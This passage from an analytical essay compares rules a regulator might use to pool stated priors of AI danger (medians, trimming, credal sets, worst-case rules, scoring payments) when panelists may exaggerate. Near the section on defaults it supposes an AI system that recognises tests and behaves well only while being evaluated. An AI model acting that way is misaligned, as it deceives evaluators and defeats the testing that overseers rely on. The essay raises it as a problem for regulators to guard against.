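Dropping one vote at each end reduced misreporting only from 20.28 to 19.53 points, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Under the two averaging rules, the results best fit a blend with 77% of the weight on the theorem's prediction and 23% on honest voting. The median worked much better because the middle student, whose vote determines the result, was on average only 2.78 points from the truth. Students at the extremes still misreported by 18.60 points under the median, but this didn't change the result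 as long as they stayed on their own side of the middle.

The experiment was a favourable test of the theorem. The researchers chose starting points for which the rules should give different results, and the students knew exactly what everyone else wanted, whereas members of a real panel would have to guess. Renault and Trannoy mention an earlier experiment on the plain mean, in which Marchese and Montefiori found only mild misreporting.

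A study of ski judges is more encouraging about trimming. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) examined 29,383 scores from top freeski halfpipe competitions. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and every score counted. The sport then moved to panels of six or seven and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The larger panel would have reduced the measured bias by at most 20% if nobody had behaved differently, but the bias fell by 66%.

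However, that fall is not statistically significant in the full sample, only in parts of it, including men's finals. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores soon after the change, so trimming may not explain the whole fall. Unlike the Cypriot students, a biased judge also risks public embarrassment, because the official results name each judge's score and strike out the ones that were dropped. A regulator could copy this by publishing every stated prior and marking those it discarded. This would probably restrain exaggeration less than it does in skiing, because ski judges have all watched the same run and share written scoring criteria, whereas an honest advocate and an honest developer can hold priors that differ a hundredfold.

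The risk of embarrassment didn't protect LIBOR from manipulation, and neither did trimming extreme submissions, which was part of the rule throughout. Banks stood to gain or lose from the rate they were helping to set. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015) note in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* that criminal and civil charges of manipulation ended in huge settlements.

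Rules that encourage exaggeration may also make people less willing to accept the result. In *Beyond Outcomes* (2018), Louis, Núñez and Xefteris had groups of three choose a number either by taking the mean or by a rule that leads to the same results but encourages people to endorse them. Under the mean, votes were on average a third of the scale away from the group's decision. Each person could then propose a revision. In these proposals, people who had used the mean gave the group's decision about 10% of the weight, compared with about 30% for people who had used the other rule. An AI developer that had publicly stated a prior of zero might also find it hard to accept a combined prior of 0.03.

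### Medians with fixed votes

A combining rule is *strategyproof* if no party can get a result it prefers by reporting a false ideal point. The median is strategyproof. Suppose the second advocate wants the combined prior to be 0.10 and the median of the honest reports is 0.006. Stating 0.5 would not change the median, because her honest report is already above it. She could change it only by stating a number below 0.006, which would move it further from 0.10. Similarly, the developers want a lower median but could only raise it by misreporting. The academic already has her ideal result.

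Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identifies all the other rules with this property that depend only on the reported ideal points, treat everyone alike and never choose a result when another would suit everyone better. Each is the median of the parties' reports and some fixed votes that the designer adds in advance. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that the number of fixed votes is one fewer than the number of parties. He also shows that the result holds for any set of options that can be placed on a line. A regulator could therefore ask the panel to choose from a short list, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, without losing the protection against exaggeration.

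With five parties there are four fixed votes to place, and the regulator can use them to set how cautious the rule is.

| Fixed votes | Result in the running example | Decision after one clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0, one at 1 | 0.004 | permit |
| Two at 0, two at 1 (the ordinary median) | 0.006 | permit |
| Four at 0.02 | 0.02 | restrict |
| One at 0, three at 1 | 0.03 | restrict |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.10 | restrict |

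With three fixed votes at 1 and one at 0, the rule returns the second-highest report. With all four at 1, it returns the highest. Four votes at 0.02 set a default that the panel can change only if all five members want to move it in the same direction. A party can't gain by exaggerating its ideal point in any of these cases, so a cautious regulator can get a cautious rule without tolerating exaggeration. The regulator has to place the fixed votes before it sees any reports, because otherwise it could arrange them to produce the result it wanted.

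The last row uses the same four values that the theorem of Louis and colleagues uses for the plain mean. A regulator content with the 0.10 that strategic parties would produce under a mean could get the same number from honest reports by adding these values as votes and taking the median. However, this rule returns the highest report whenever all five are below 0.2.

### Several levels of harm

So far the parties have reported one probability for one definition of "dangerous". But the regulator may not have decided whether "dangerous" means a system that could kill a hundred people or one that could kill ten thousand. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, extend Moulin's approach to this situation. They consider decisions where nobody can pay experts for accuracy because the outcome is too far off or a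 wrong decision would be catastrophic, as with volcanic eruptions and irreversible global warming. They also worry about conflicts of interest, for example on advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows the committees' recommendations about 70% of the time.

Each expert states a probability for every level on a scale of harm, and in the simplest version the regulator takes the median at each level. No expert can then bring the combined probability at any level closer to the number she wants by misstating her own, even if nobody knows in advance which level the regulator will use. If every expert thinks that ten thousand deaths are no more likely than a hundred, the medians will also be in that order.

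Laraki and Varloot measure disagreement level by level because a more familiar measure, adding up the differences between two experts' probabilities for each outcome, ignores the size of the harm. It treats "certainly no harm" as equally far from "certainly minor harm" and "certainly catastrophe". An expert who cares about the size of the harm would put catastrophe further away.

They think the median's main drawback is a lack of diversity. When the experts' distributions can be clearly ordered from optimistic to pessimistic, the combined distribution is the middle expert's. Their alternative guarantees that if two of five experts are certain of catastrophe and three are certain there will be none, the combined probability of catastrophe is 0.4. For a single level and five equal experts, this means placing the fixed votes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The guarantee is attractive when experts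 are nearly certain, but with the small probabilities typical of AI danger, the combined probability is always the most alarmed expert's.

### A yes-or-no decision turns reports into votes

All these results protect the honest reporting of ideal points, which may differ from the priors that parties hold. When the only options are to permit or restrict, a party cares only whether the combined prior is above or below the critical prior. Each report then acts as a vote, and the combining rule determines how many votes a restriction needs.

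Suppose five parties can each report a prior from 0 to 1, and each reports whichever extreme suits it. After one clean result, a plain mean leads to restriction if just one party reports 1, because that report alone brings the mean to 0.2. If the highest and lowest reports are dropped, it takes two parties, and with the median it takes three. With the log-odds average, the number depends on how close to 0 and 1 the reports can be. If they must stay at least one in a billion away, two parties reporting the maximum are enough, but if the limit is one in a trillion, it takes three. A limit chosen only to keep the software from crashing could therefore change how many parties it takes to restrict an AI system.

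For a regulator that wants a simple majority to decide, the median is at least the most transparent method. But a majority can vote for something that its members' own priors don't justify under the regulator's cost ratio, and disputes shift to who sits on the panel. Suppose that two more advocates join the panel in the running example, with held priors of 0.05 and 0.08. The median of the seven held priors is then 0.03, so the decision after one clean result changes from permit to restrict, although nobody has exaggerated or learned anything new. After a second clean result, the critical prior rises to 0.091, and honest reports would lead to a permit. But if the four advocates give the benefits of a safe system as little weight as the advocate in the incentive audit does, they still want a restriction, and they can get one if each states 0.10.

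Developers can do the same. If the regulator had started with a panel that restricted the system, adding two more developers could have reversed the decision.

One defence is to give each interest a fixed share of the weight, however many people represent it. Laraki and Varloot work out versions of their rules for weighted experts. If developers together have 40% of the weight, advocates 40% and academics 20%, then four advocates have 10% each and the weighted median remains 0.006. Adding advocates no longer moves the median, but parties will instead argue over the shares and over who counts as an academic. The academic decides every case in which the developers and the advocates disagree, so the regulator should audit that seat especially carefully. It could also choose the academic at random from a pool it settled before the case arose.

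### Can a better formula recover the detail?

Counting votes throws away a lot of information, since a held prior of 0.0098 and one of 0.0001 both count as one vote to permit. Li, Rosen and Suen, in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, show that this loss isn't specific to the median. In their model, a committee of two must accept or reject a proposal. Each member has private evidence, and they differ in how much evidence they need to accept. Their behaviour depends only on a ratio that combines their priors with how bad they consider mistakes, so it doesn't matter which of the two makes them differ.

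If the committee tried to use all the detail in both reports, a slightly stronger report from either member could change the decision. The member keener to accept would then overstate her evidence, and the other would understate his. Li and colleagues prove that this happens under any procedure that gives a definite decision for each pair of reports and never counts stronger evidence against acceptance. In equilibrium, each member's evidence affects the decision only through a limited number of ranked categories, as with a yes-or-no vote or a score out of ten. The categories can be finer when the members' interests are closer. This resembles the cheap-talk result for a single developer.

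Members also vote strategically within those categories. In Li and colleagues' example, each member of a hiring committee favours candidates from his own field, and lowers his standard for them because he expects his colleagues to raise theirs. The members therefore disagree more often than their real differences would require. A committee with a suitable voting rule can still serve all its members better than leaving the decision to one of them, because even a coarse vote pools some of what they know.

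People may also change their minds when they hear what others know. Moulin's theorem assumes that each party's ideal point doesn't depend on anyone else's information, but an academic who learned that an advocate had found a serious flaw would presumably want a higher number. In *Voting with Interdependent Values*, Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022) study voters whose ideal points are a weighted average of their own information and everyone else's. If each voter's information can point in only one of two directions, a series of votes can reach the result a majority would choose if all the information were public. Each vote has to be between the two most extreme remaining options, and the chair has to announce the tally before the next vote.

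Gershkov and colleagues show that no voting procedure will reliably reach that result once voters can also exaggerate how strong their information is. Taking the median can still select the option that would win a majority among people who know only their own information. A panel on AI danger therefore has reason to share checkable evidence, such as test logs and incident reports, before anyone states a number, so that the vote only has to resolve disagreements that evidence can't settle.

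### Limiting the permitted reports

The case for the median is weaker when the decision is a matter of degree, such as how many test prompts to require or how strict a system's safeguards should be. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, compares the mean and the median for such decisions when members have private information and would want to take each other's into account. He finds that the mean is better for the group as a whole if the designer chooses the best possible set of permitted reports. This holds for any number of members if their information is uniformly distributed, and for a wider class of distributions if the group is large. The median makes little use of how far the other reports are from the middle, though it may be harder to manipulate.

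In practice, choosing the permitted reports could mean capping them. The next table uses the plain mean and again assumes that each party wants the combined prior to be as close as possible to its held prior.

| Highest permitted report | Result of strategic reporting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.008 |

A cap of 0.02 brings the mean close to the median of 0.006, but it prevents both advocates from stating the priors they honestly hold. To choose a good cap, the regulator needs to know roughly where honest opinion lies, which is what it convened the panel to find out. If the combined number is used in a yes-or-no rule, the cap also determines how many panelists must state the maximum to trigger a restriction. After one clean result, two advocates who state the maximum can get the system restricted under a cap of 0.03 but not under a cap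 of 0.02.

Rausser and colleagues disagree that narrowing the range of allowed reports helps. In their model, each party has private information and a known bias, and the decision-maker averages the reports. The parties exaggerate, then exaggerate further to offset one another, and without limits on the reports they would never stop. In the cases the researchers can solve fully, making the allowed range narrower than the range of possible information leaves the parties worse off, while making it wider has no effect. Similarly, in the table, a cap of 0.5 gives the same result as no cap because the second advocate never needs to state more than 0.5.

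They attribute much of the difference from earlier work to their parties having different, publicly known biases. Most of the closest earlier models treat the parties as alike before they receive their information. A panel of developers and advocates fits their assumption better. They also find that when only the lower limit binds, the party with the strongest upward bias does best and the party with the strongest downward bias does worst. Small probabilities create this situation because everyone who wants a lower number soon reaches the lower limit of zero.

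Rosar judges a rule by the total welfare of the committee's members, which is a reasonable standard for a board dividing its own budget. A regulator deciding about AI danger also has to consider people outside the panel. The choice of standard matters even if only the members count. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, find that more trimming raises the members' average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst. A regulator that mainly wants to avoid a result that one side finds intolerable therefore has some reason to trim less, even though that leaves more room for exaggeration.

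## Using the worst case or the whole range of stated priors

Reducing five stated priors to one number hides how far apart they are. A regulator can preserve this disagreement by using a *credal set*, a set of probabilities each of which it treats as admissible. The simplest credal set contains every probability from the lowest stated prior to the highest, which in the running example means from 0.001 to 0.10.

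### Why keep the range

The philosophical case for credal sets starts from the difference between knowing a chance and being ignorant of it. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, compares a coin that you know to be fair with a mystery coin whose chance of heads you know only to be between 0.05 and 0.95. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that the right belief about the mystery coin is the whole set of probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. He objects that someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5, as they would for the fair coin, is acting as if they had a reason to rule out the other chances.

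The prior for an AI catastrophe looks more like the mystery coin than the fair one. With a credal set, the regulator also doesn't have to decide whose prior is correct. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, point out that such a set can represent the collective report of several forecasters who disagree.

Evidence still counts, because the regulator can apply Bayes' theorem to every prior in the set. After the clean test, the range falls from 0.001–0.10 to 0.0001–0.011. The cut-off for these updated probabilities is 0.001, which is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.0099 for the priors.

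However, the set doesn't record how many people hold each view. It would be the same if four parties had stated 0.001 and one had stated 0.10. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that credal sets face the same charge of arbitrariness they were meant to avoid. A regulator who can't defend 0.0282 as the right prior will also find it hard to defend ending the set at 0.10 rather than 0.12. Carr would replace the set with uncertainty about what to believe. For a regulator, this would presumably mean giving each stated prior a weight, which leads back to averaging.

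### Four ways to decide with a range

Treat restriction as the baseline, with a payoff of zero. Permitting a safe system then gains 1, and permitting a dangerous one loses 999.

A *worst-case rule* judges permission by the highest stated prior, since permission does worst under that one. The regulator permits the system only if that prior is below the critical prior. After one clean result, the highest prior, 0.10, is far above the critical prior, 0.0099, so the system stays off the market.

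What economists call the Hurwicz criterion is a fixed mix of the highest and lowest priors, with weight α on the highest and the rest on the lowest. If α is 0.25, the mix is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.001, or about 0.026, and the regulator still restricts. The regulator would permit only if α were below about 0.09.

*Minimax regret* uses both ends of the range in a different way. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) defines an action's regret as how much worse it does than the action that would be best if the relevant unknowns were known. The rule chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here the unknown is which prior in the set is right.

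With only two actions, this comes down to a simple comparison. Consider just the cases in which the test comes back clean. The likelihood ratio times the cost ratio is 99.9, so under a prior of p the expected losses from permitting and from restricting are in the proportion 99.9p to 1 − p. Write c for the critical prior, 1/100.9. Then

regret of permitting = 99.9p − (1 − p) = 100.9 × (p − c), if p is above c

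regret of restricting = (1 − p) − 99.9p = 100.9 × (c − p), if p is below c

and each regret is otherwise zero. Permitting has its largest regret at the highest prior, h, and restricting has its largest regret at the lowest, l. When c lies between them, the regulator should restrict if

h − c > c − l

which is the same as

(l + h)/2 > c

So minimax regret compares the midpoint of the range with the critical prior c. If both ends of the range are on the same side of c, the midpoint is too, and the comparison still gives the right answer. In the running example, the largest regret is 9.09 for permitting and 0.90 for restricting. The midpoint is 0.0505, about five times the critical prior.

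The regulator could also update both ends first and then take the midpoint, which gives 0.0055, above the cut-off of 0.001. The decision is the same here, but the order matters when someone states a prior close to 1.

A *unanimity rule* changes the default only if the change is the better choice under every prior in the set. After one clean result the parties still disagree, so the default stands. A system that is off the market stays off because the two advocates oppose its sale, and one already on sale stays on sale because the other three oppose withdrawing it.

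| Rule | Number compared with the critical prior | Decision after one clean result | Clean results needed for permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.10 | restrict | 3 |
| Minimax regret | 0.0505 | restrict | 2 |
| Mix with a quarter of the weight on the highest | 0.026 | restrict | 2 |
| Unanimity, restriction as default | 0.10 | restrict | 3 |
| Unanimity, permission as default | 0.001 | permit | 0 |

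### Whether range rules make gaming worse

Whether a rule built on the most extreme reports rewards exaggeration depends on the measure used. One measure is how much a party gains by stating something other than its held prior. Another is how few parties can settle the decision whatever the others state. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as the next table shows. The third column again assumes that each party wants the resulting number to be as close as possible to its held prior. The last two columns give the number of parties, out of five, that can force each decision after one clean result.

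| Rule | Result of honest reports | Result of strategic reports | To force restriction | To force permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 5 |
| Minimax regret | 0.0505 | 0.10 | 1 | 5 |
| Mix with 5% on the highest | 0.006 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |
| Mix with 0.5% on the highest | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| Unanimity, permission as default | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5 | 1 |
| Median, for comparison | 0.006 | 0.006 | 3 | 3 |

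The worst-case rule uses the highest reported prior. This makes it one of Moulin's strategyproof rules, with every fixed vote set at 1, so it gets a perfect score on the measure of gain. It gets the worst possible score on the other measure, because a single party can keep any system off the market by reporting a high enough prior.

That party does not have to believe that the system is dangerous enough to restrict. The advocate in the incentive audit wants a restriction after one clean result if its held prior is above 0.0001. It could hold a prior of 0.0002, state 0.01 and get the restriction, even if the other four parties stated zero.

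The worst-case rule also becomes stricter as the panel grows. Suppose one in ten of the people the regulator might invite would state a prior above 0.0099. If their views are independent, the rule restricts the system 41% of the time with a panel of five and 88% of the time with a panel of twenty, even though both panels are drawn from the same pool.

Mixing the two ends brings back the reward for exaggeration. Whoever wants a lower number pushes the bottom end towards 0, and whoever wants a higher one pushes the top end towards 1. If both go all the way, the result is α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α. In general, when the parties have ideal points, the result is the median of the lowest ideal point, the highest ideal point and α. With α at 5%, honest reports give 0.006 and the system is permitted, while strategic reports give 0.05 and it is not. That 0.05 is the weight the regulator chose and reflects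 nothing the parties know. With α at one half, as under minimax regret, the second advocate only has to state 0.2 to bring the midpoint to her ideal of 0.10.

When parties care only about permission or restriction, the regulator learns nothing from their stated priors. As long as at least one party wants each outcome, they will push the ends of the range as far as they need to, and the decision will depend only on whether α is above the critical prior. A regulator who sets α at 5% has therefore decided, before hearing from anyone, to restrict after one clean result and to permit after two.

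### What the default decides

Under a unanimity rule, a single panel member can preserve the default. When restriction is the default, the unanimity rule is equivalent to the worst-case rule, because every prior favours permission exactly when the highest one does. When permission is the default, one developer who states a prior of 0.001 can keep the system on sale even if four other parties state 0.10.

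As a result, the same evidence leads to different decisions about the same system. If the system needs a licence, one clean result isn't enough to release it, but if it is already on sale, it can stay there without one. A developer therefore gains by releasing a system before the rule takes effect, or by presenting a new system as an update to an old one. A regulator that uses either rule has to define the default by what the system can do rather than by its name or release date.

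Sometimes no amount of testing will change the default. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* finds that when even unlimited data would leave a policy's effect somewhere within a range, rules that maximise welfare in the worst case keep the status quo whatever the data show. This criticism of worst-case rules goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951.

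AI testing has a version of this problem, because people dispute both how likely danger was before a test and what the result means. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes a machine learning method that applies Bayes' rule to every combination of a prior from one set and a likelihood from another. Suppose a regulator uses this method, and one advocate argues that the system recognises tests and behaves well during them. Under that theory a dangerous system passes as often as a safe one, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1. The top of the updated range then stays at 0.10 however many clean results there are, and the worst-case rule never permits the system.

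The advocate may be right about the tests, but a party that merely wants a restriction can make the same argument, and it sounds more reasonable than a prior of 0.9999. If a regulator guards against exaggerated priors but lets each party choose its own likelihood ratio, parties can exaggerate through the likelihood ratio instead. The regulator would do better to settle that ratio separately, using evidence on whether the system behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

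The better default depends largely on which mistake the regulator can undo. It can lift a restriction after more tests, though this delays the release, but it can't recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. That favours restriction as the default for irreversible releases. How many parties should be able to keep the default in force is a separate question.

### Certainty that no test can change

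Evidence cannot change a stated prior of exactly 0 or 1. A prior of 0 has odds of 0, which stay at 0 when multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio. A prior of 1 has infinite odds, which stay infinite for any likelihood ratio above zero. So if one party states 0 and another states 1, the credal set runs from 0 to 1 however many tests are run.

Some formulas for combining forecasts are designed to give certainty this power. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) includes a formula for two experts in which a forecast of 0 or 1 from either expert becomes the combined forecast. This is sensible if the experts are honest and reason correctly, because they would then be certain only if they had seen conclusive evidence. But it is a bad way to treat a forecast from someone who wants a particular decision, because that person may claim certainty without such evidence.

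Banning priors of 0 and 1 is not enough to prevent exaggeration. Under the worst-case rule, a highest stated prior of 0.9 takes four clean results to overcome, 0.99 takes five and 0.999 takes six. An advocate gives up nothing by adding another nine, but the developer then needs one more clean result.

The midpoint rule can handle certainty much better if the regulator combines the priors before updating. When the ends are 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5, and three clean results bring the product just below 1. If the regulator updates the ends first, they stay at 0 and 1, the midpoint stays at 0.5 and the system never gets permission. Strictly, only updating first minimises regret over what the parties might believe after the test, but a regulator that expects exaggeration should probably combine the priors first anyway.

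### Narrowing the range

Dropping the extreme reports works better for a range than for an average. If the regulator discards the lowest and highest priors in the running example, the range shrinks to 0.004 to 0.03. The worst-case rule then uses the second-highest report. The rule is still strategyproof, and it takes two parties to push that report above the critical prior.

Some theoretical work addresses how many reports to drop. Research on combining forecasts robustly has mostly dealt with honest experts whose information is unknown, but *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes a recent turn towards experts who err or misreport. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider a panel with up to k adversaries, who know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can collude. The other members are honest and equally accurate, and each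 reports only "low" or "high". The rule maker wants to do almost as well as someone who knew which members were honest and how their information was related. If the penalty is the absolute error and adversaries make up a small enough share of the panel, the best rule is to drop the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. If the penalty is the squared error, the best rule is a different formula.

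Two of their assumptions fit AI danger badly. The first is that a "low" signal must bring an expert's probability below one half and a "high" signal must bring it above, whereas all five parties in the running example are at 0.10 or less. The second, which matters even more, is that members can make only two possible reports. Guo and Kong show that when members report probabilities instead, a single adversary can make the whole panel useless. Suppose that one honest member knows whether the event will happen and the other honest members know only that the odds are even. The adversary reports the opposite of what the informed member reports, so the rule maker always sees one 0, one 1 and a row of 0.5s, and can do no better than answer 0.5.

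Dropping the extremes here would discard the prior of the only person who knew anything. Real panels rarely include someone who is certain and right, but they could include an engineer who has found a serious flaw and whose prior looks just like an exaggerated one. This is another reason to have parties share checkable evidence before they state a number.

Capping the ends of the range has a different effect under each rule. Under the worst-case rule, a cap limits how long one party can keep the system off the market. If nobody may state more than 0.5, three clean results are always enough. Under a mix, a cap doesn't recover any information, because parties who would have stated 1 state the cap instead. Suppose the mix puts 5% of the weight on the highest prior and the parties want opposite decisions. With a cap of 0.20, the highest prior contributes 0.0100 and the system stays off the market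 after one clean result. With a cap of 0.19, it contributes 0.0095 and the system goes on sale, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

The regulator can also limit the extremes by setting the width of the range in advance. Statisticians do this with an ε-contamination class, the set of priors formed by mixing a central prior with a small share, ε, of any other prior. The regulator could use the median as the central prior and let ε stand for the chance that the median expert's way of thinking is wrong. With a median of 0.006 and ε at 1%, the range runs from about 0.0059 to 0.0159, so the worst-case rule restricts after one clean result. With ε at 0.3%, the top of the range is about 0.0090 and the rule permits. The most extreme parties can no longer move either end by exaggerating further. But with ε at 1%, the academic knows that the regulator will add almost 0.01 to her number, so she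 has a reason to state a lower one.

The regulator could instead accept only priors that come with a model the party can defend. A developer who states 0.001 would have to explain what chain of events the number describes, where each step's probability comes from and what observations would count against it. This makes it harder to invent a number, and it lets the regulator use evidence that couldn't test the number alone. For example, if the model implies that a certain kind of minor failure is rare and incident reports show that it is common, the regulator has grounds to reject the prior.

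But someone must judge the defences, and their rulings can decide the case. In the running example, rejecting the second advocate's prior leaves the top of the range at 0.03 and doesn't change the decision after one clean result. Rejecting the first advocate's prior as well lowers the top to 0.006, and the system goes on sale. A party that chooses its own model can also choose its answer, as a company could when estimating Tegmark's Compton constant. And developers can afford more modellers than campaign groups can, so without safeguards the better-funded side could easily win even if its prior is no better supported. The regulator should therefore publish the standard of proof before it sees any priors, and apply it to low numbers as strictly as to high ones.

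### When each party reports a range

An honest expert may not have a single prior to report. Suppose the second developer can say only that the probability of danger is between 0.001 and 0.02. If asked for one number, this developer would have to invent precision, so it seems fairer to let each party state a range and to build the credal set from all the ranges.

An advocate can exaggerate while sounding humble by saying that nobody knows and stating a range from 0 to 1. Under a worst-case rule, or a unanimity rule with restriction as the default, that range does more to secure a restriction than a single prior of 0.985, because no test can shift it. If the unanimity rule's default is permission, a developer can block a restriction by claiming the same ignorance.

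*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) notes that a bookmaker who quotes separate prices for buying and selling a bet may similarly pretend to be less certain than they are, in order to get better terms. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an extreme case. If the other bettor already knows the outcome, the bookmaker's only safe prices are those that correspond to the range from 0 to 1. The bookmaker then neither wins nor loses, and nobody learns anything from the prices. An advocate betting against a developer who knows the system far better would be in much the same position as this bookmaker.

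Paying people for accuracy keeps them honest about single probabilities when they have nothing else at stake. For ranges, Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous scoring rule with a single-number payout can make the honest range always better than any other report. Their examples show how the obvious attempts to design such a rule fail.

One way to score a stated range is to use whichever end turns out to be closer to the truth. If the event happens, the penalty is the squared distance from the top end to 1, and if it doesn't, the penalty is the squared distance from the bottom end to 0. The range from 0 to 1 then always gets a penalty of zero, so everyone will state it.

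Adding a penalty for width overcorrects. If the extra penalty equals the width, an honest range from 0.25 to 0.75 gets a total penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whatever happens, while stating 0.5 for both ends gets a penalty of only 1/4.

Scoring both ends of the range and adding the penalties also fails, because the payment then rewards people for claiming precision they don't have. Someone who knows nothing and honestly states a range of 0 to 1 has one end exactly right and the other wrong by 1, for a total penalty of 1. If they falsely state 0.5 for both ends instead, the penalty is 0.25 for each, or 0.5 in total, whatever the outcome.

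Schoenfield's argument shows why no cleverer formula will help when there are just two outcomes. It measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes three assumptions:

- For single probabilities, the score varies continuously, from 0 for complete confidence in a falsehood to 1 for complete confidence in the truth.
- No range scores outside that scale.
- No coherent belief, whether a range or a single probability, does worse than some other belief in one outcome without doing better in the other.

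As a single probability rises from 0 to 1, its score if the system is dangerous moves continuously from 0 to 1. So for any range, some probability p has the same score as the range if the system is dangerous. If p and the range had different scores when the system is safe, one of them would be better in that outcome and no worse in the other, which the third assumption rules out. Therefore p is exactly as accurate as the range in both outcomes, and a payment for accuracy gives no reason to state the range.

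Joyce holds both that rational belief is a matter of accuracy and that some evidence calls for a set of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that these views are incompatible, using a slightly more general version of the theorem that Seidenfeld and colleagues published in 2012. A regulator doesn't have to settle that dispute, but it can't reward honest ranges as simply as it can reward honest single probabilities.

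Seidenfeld and colleagues offer a way out, which is to score the bottom end first and use the top end's score only to break ties. A forecaster who judges each report by its worst expected score will then state both ends honestly. But the forecaster has to care more about the tiniest improvement in the bottom end's score than about any improvement in the top end's. Rewarding the scores with money wouldn't create that priority, because a large enough payment for the top end would make up for a small loss on the bottom end.

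With an ordinary quadratic score, a cautious forecaster reveals only one number. Schervish and colleagues show that a forecaster who judges reports by their worst case will state 0.5 if the range contains it, and otherwise the end nearer to 0.5. For AI danger that is usually the top end, so the second developer, whose range is 0.001 to 0.02, would state 0.02. A regulator that wants only the worst case from a disinterested but cautious expert can therefore get it without asking for a range.

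### Choosing the combining rule at random

Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to indecision. Someone whose belief is a range of probabilities can't rank two reports if one does better under the bottom of the range and the other under the top. They show that, without help from the decision-maker, any payment rule under which honesty is never worse than another report must pay the same for every report.

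They propose that the decision-maker announce in advance how it will turn a range into a decision. The forecaster then receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision-maker gains or loses. An honest range leads to the best decision under the announced rule, so no other report pays more.

Other reports may pay just as much, however. If the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, a forecaster whose range is 0.4 to 0.6 can report 0.5 alone, or 0.3 to 0.7, without changing the decision or the payment. Singh and colleagues show that any fixed rule has this weakness if it prefers one option to another whenever that option is better under every probability in the range. They therefore have the decision-maker choose the rule at random after receiving the report. For a yes-or-no event, this means drawing the weight α on the top end, with every value from 0 to 1 possible. The forecaster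 knows how the draw works but not its result. A report with the right midpoint but the wrong ends would lead to a worse decision under most other weights, so only the honest range does best on average. In a simulation with a belief of 0.4 to 0.6, the honest range was the only best report under the random rule, but not under the fixed midpoint or worst-case rules.

The result holds only if the forecaster adopts the drawn weight when judging their own range, which is a strong assumption about people who may have firm views on caution. The decision must also change with every change in the probability. A choice between permitting and restricting doesn't qualify, because every prior below 0.0099 leads to the same action after one clean result. Suppose the second developer believes the probability is between 0.001 and 0.02. The random rule permits the system if the weight on the top end is below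 about 0.47, and restricts it otherwise. A report of 0 to 0.021 switches at the same weight and earns the same payment, so the regulator learns the switching point but not the two ends of the developer's range. A decision about how many test prompts to require would work better, since the best number can vary smoothly with the prior.

The result no longer holds when the forecaster has an outside stake, meaning a gain or loss from the decision itself, because Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster's only interest is the payment. A developer that wants permission can state a range from 0 to 0. Every weighted mix of 0 and 0 is 0, so the random draw has no effect. An advocate who wants a restriction can do the same by stating a range from 1 to 1.

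A large enough share of the consequences could in principle outweigh an expert's stake in the decision. Suppose that wrongly restricting a safe system costs society $10 billion, so that permitting a dangerous one costs $9.99 trillion, and that permission is worth $1 billion to the developer either way. With a 1% share, the developer would lose about $100 billion if the system proved dangerous. It would still want permission whenever the probability of danger after the test was below 0.011, which is 11 times the regulator's cut-off. After one clean result, that corresponds to a held prior of about 0.10, as high as the second advocate's. The developer's share would have to be 100% to bring its cut-off within 10% of the regulator's, and no company could pay $9.99 trillion. The random rule is therefore most useful with experts like the academic, if she really has no stake in the decision.

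## Paying for accuracy when the reporter has a stake in the decision

Most people who know an AI system well also gain or lose from its release, so a regulator can't collect priors only from people like the academic. It could pay everyone else enough for accuracy to outweigh their outside stakes, but at the small probabilities typical of AI danger, this takes an extraordinary amount of money.

### Why an ordinary score is too weak

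Suppose nobody has tested the system yet, so the critical prior is 0.001. A developer holds a prior of 0.003, and permission is worth $1 billion to it. The regulator will restrict the system if the developer reports its prior honestly, but will permit it if the developer reports a number just under 0.001.

The regulator offers the quadratic score multiplied by a scale K, so the payment can reach K dollars. Misreporting then costs the developer, on average, K times the squared distance between its held and stated priors:

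cost of the lie = K × (0.003 − 0.001)² = K × 0.000004

The lie costs the developer $1 billion only when K is $250 trillion, roughly twice what the world economy produces in a year. With a more realistic K of $10 million, it costs $40.

The *logarithmic score* does better. It pays K times the natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to whatever happened. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the score works as a fine unless the regulator adds a fixed fee. For the same lie,

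cost of the lie = K × [0.003 × ln(0.003/0.001) + 0.997 × ln(0.997/0.999)]

= K × (0.003296 − 0.001998)

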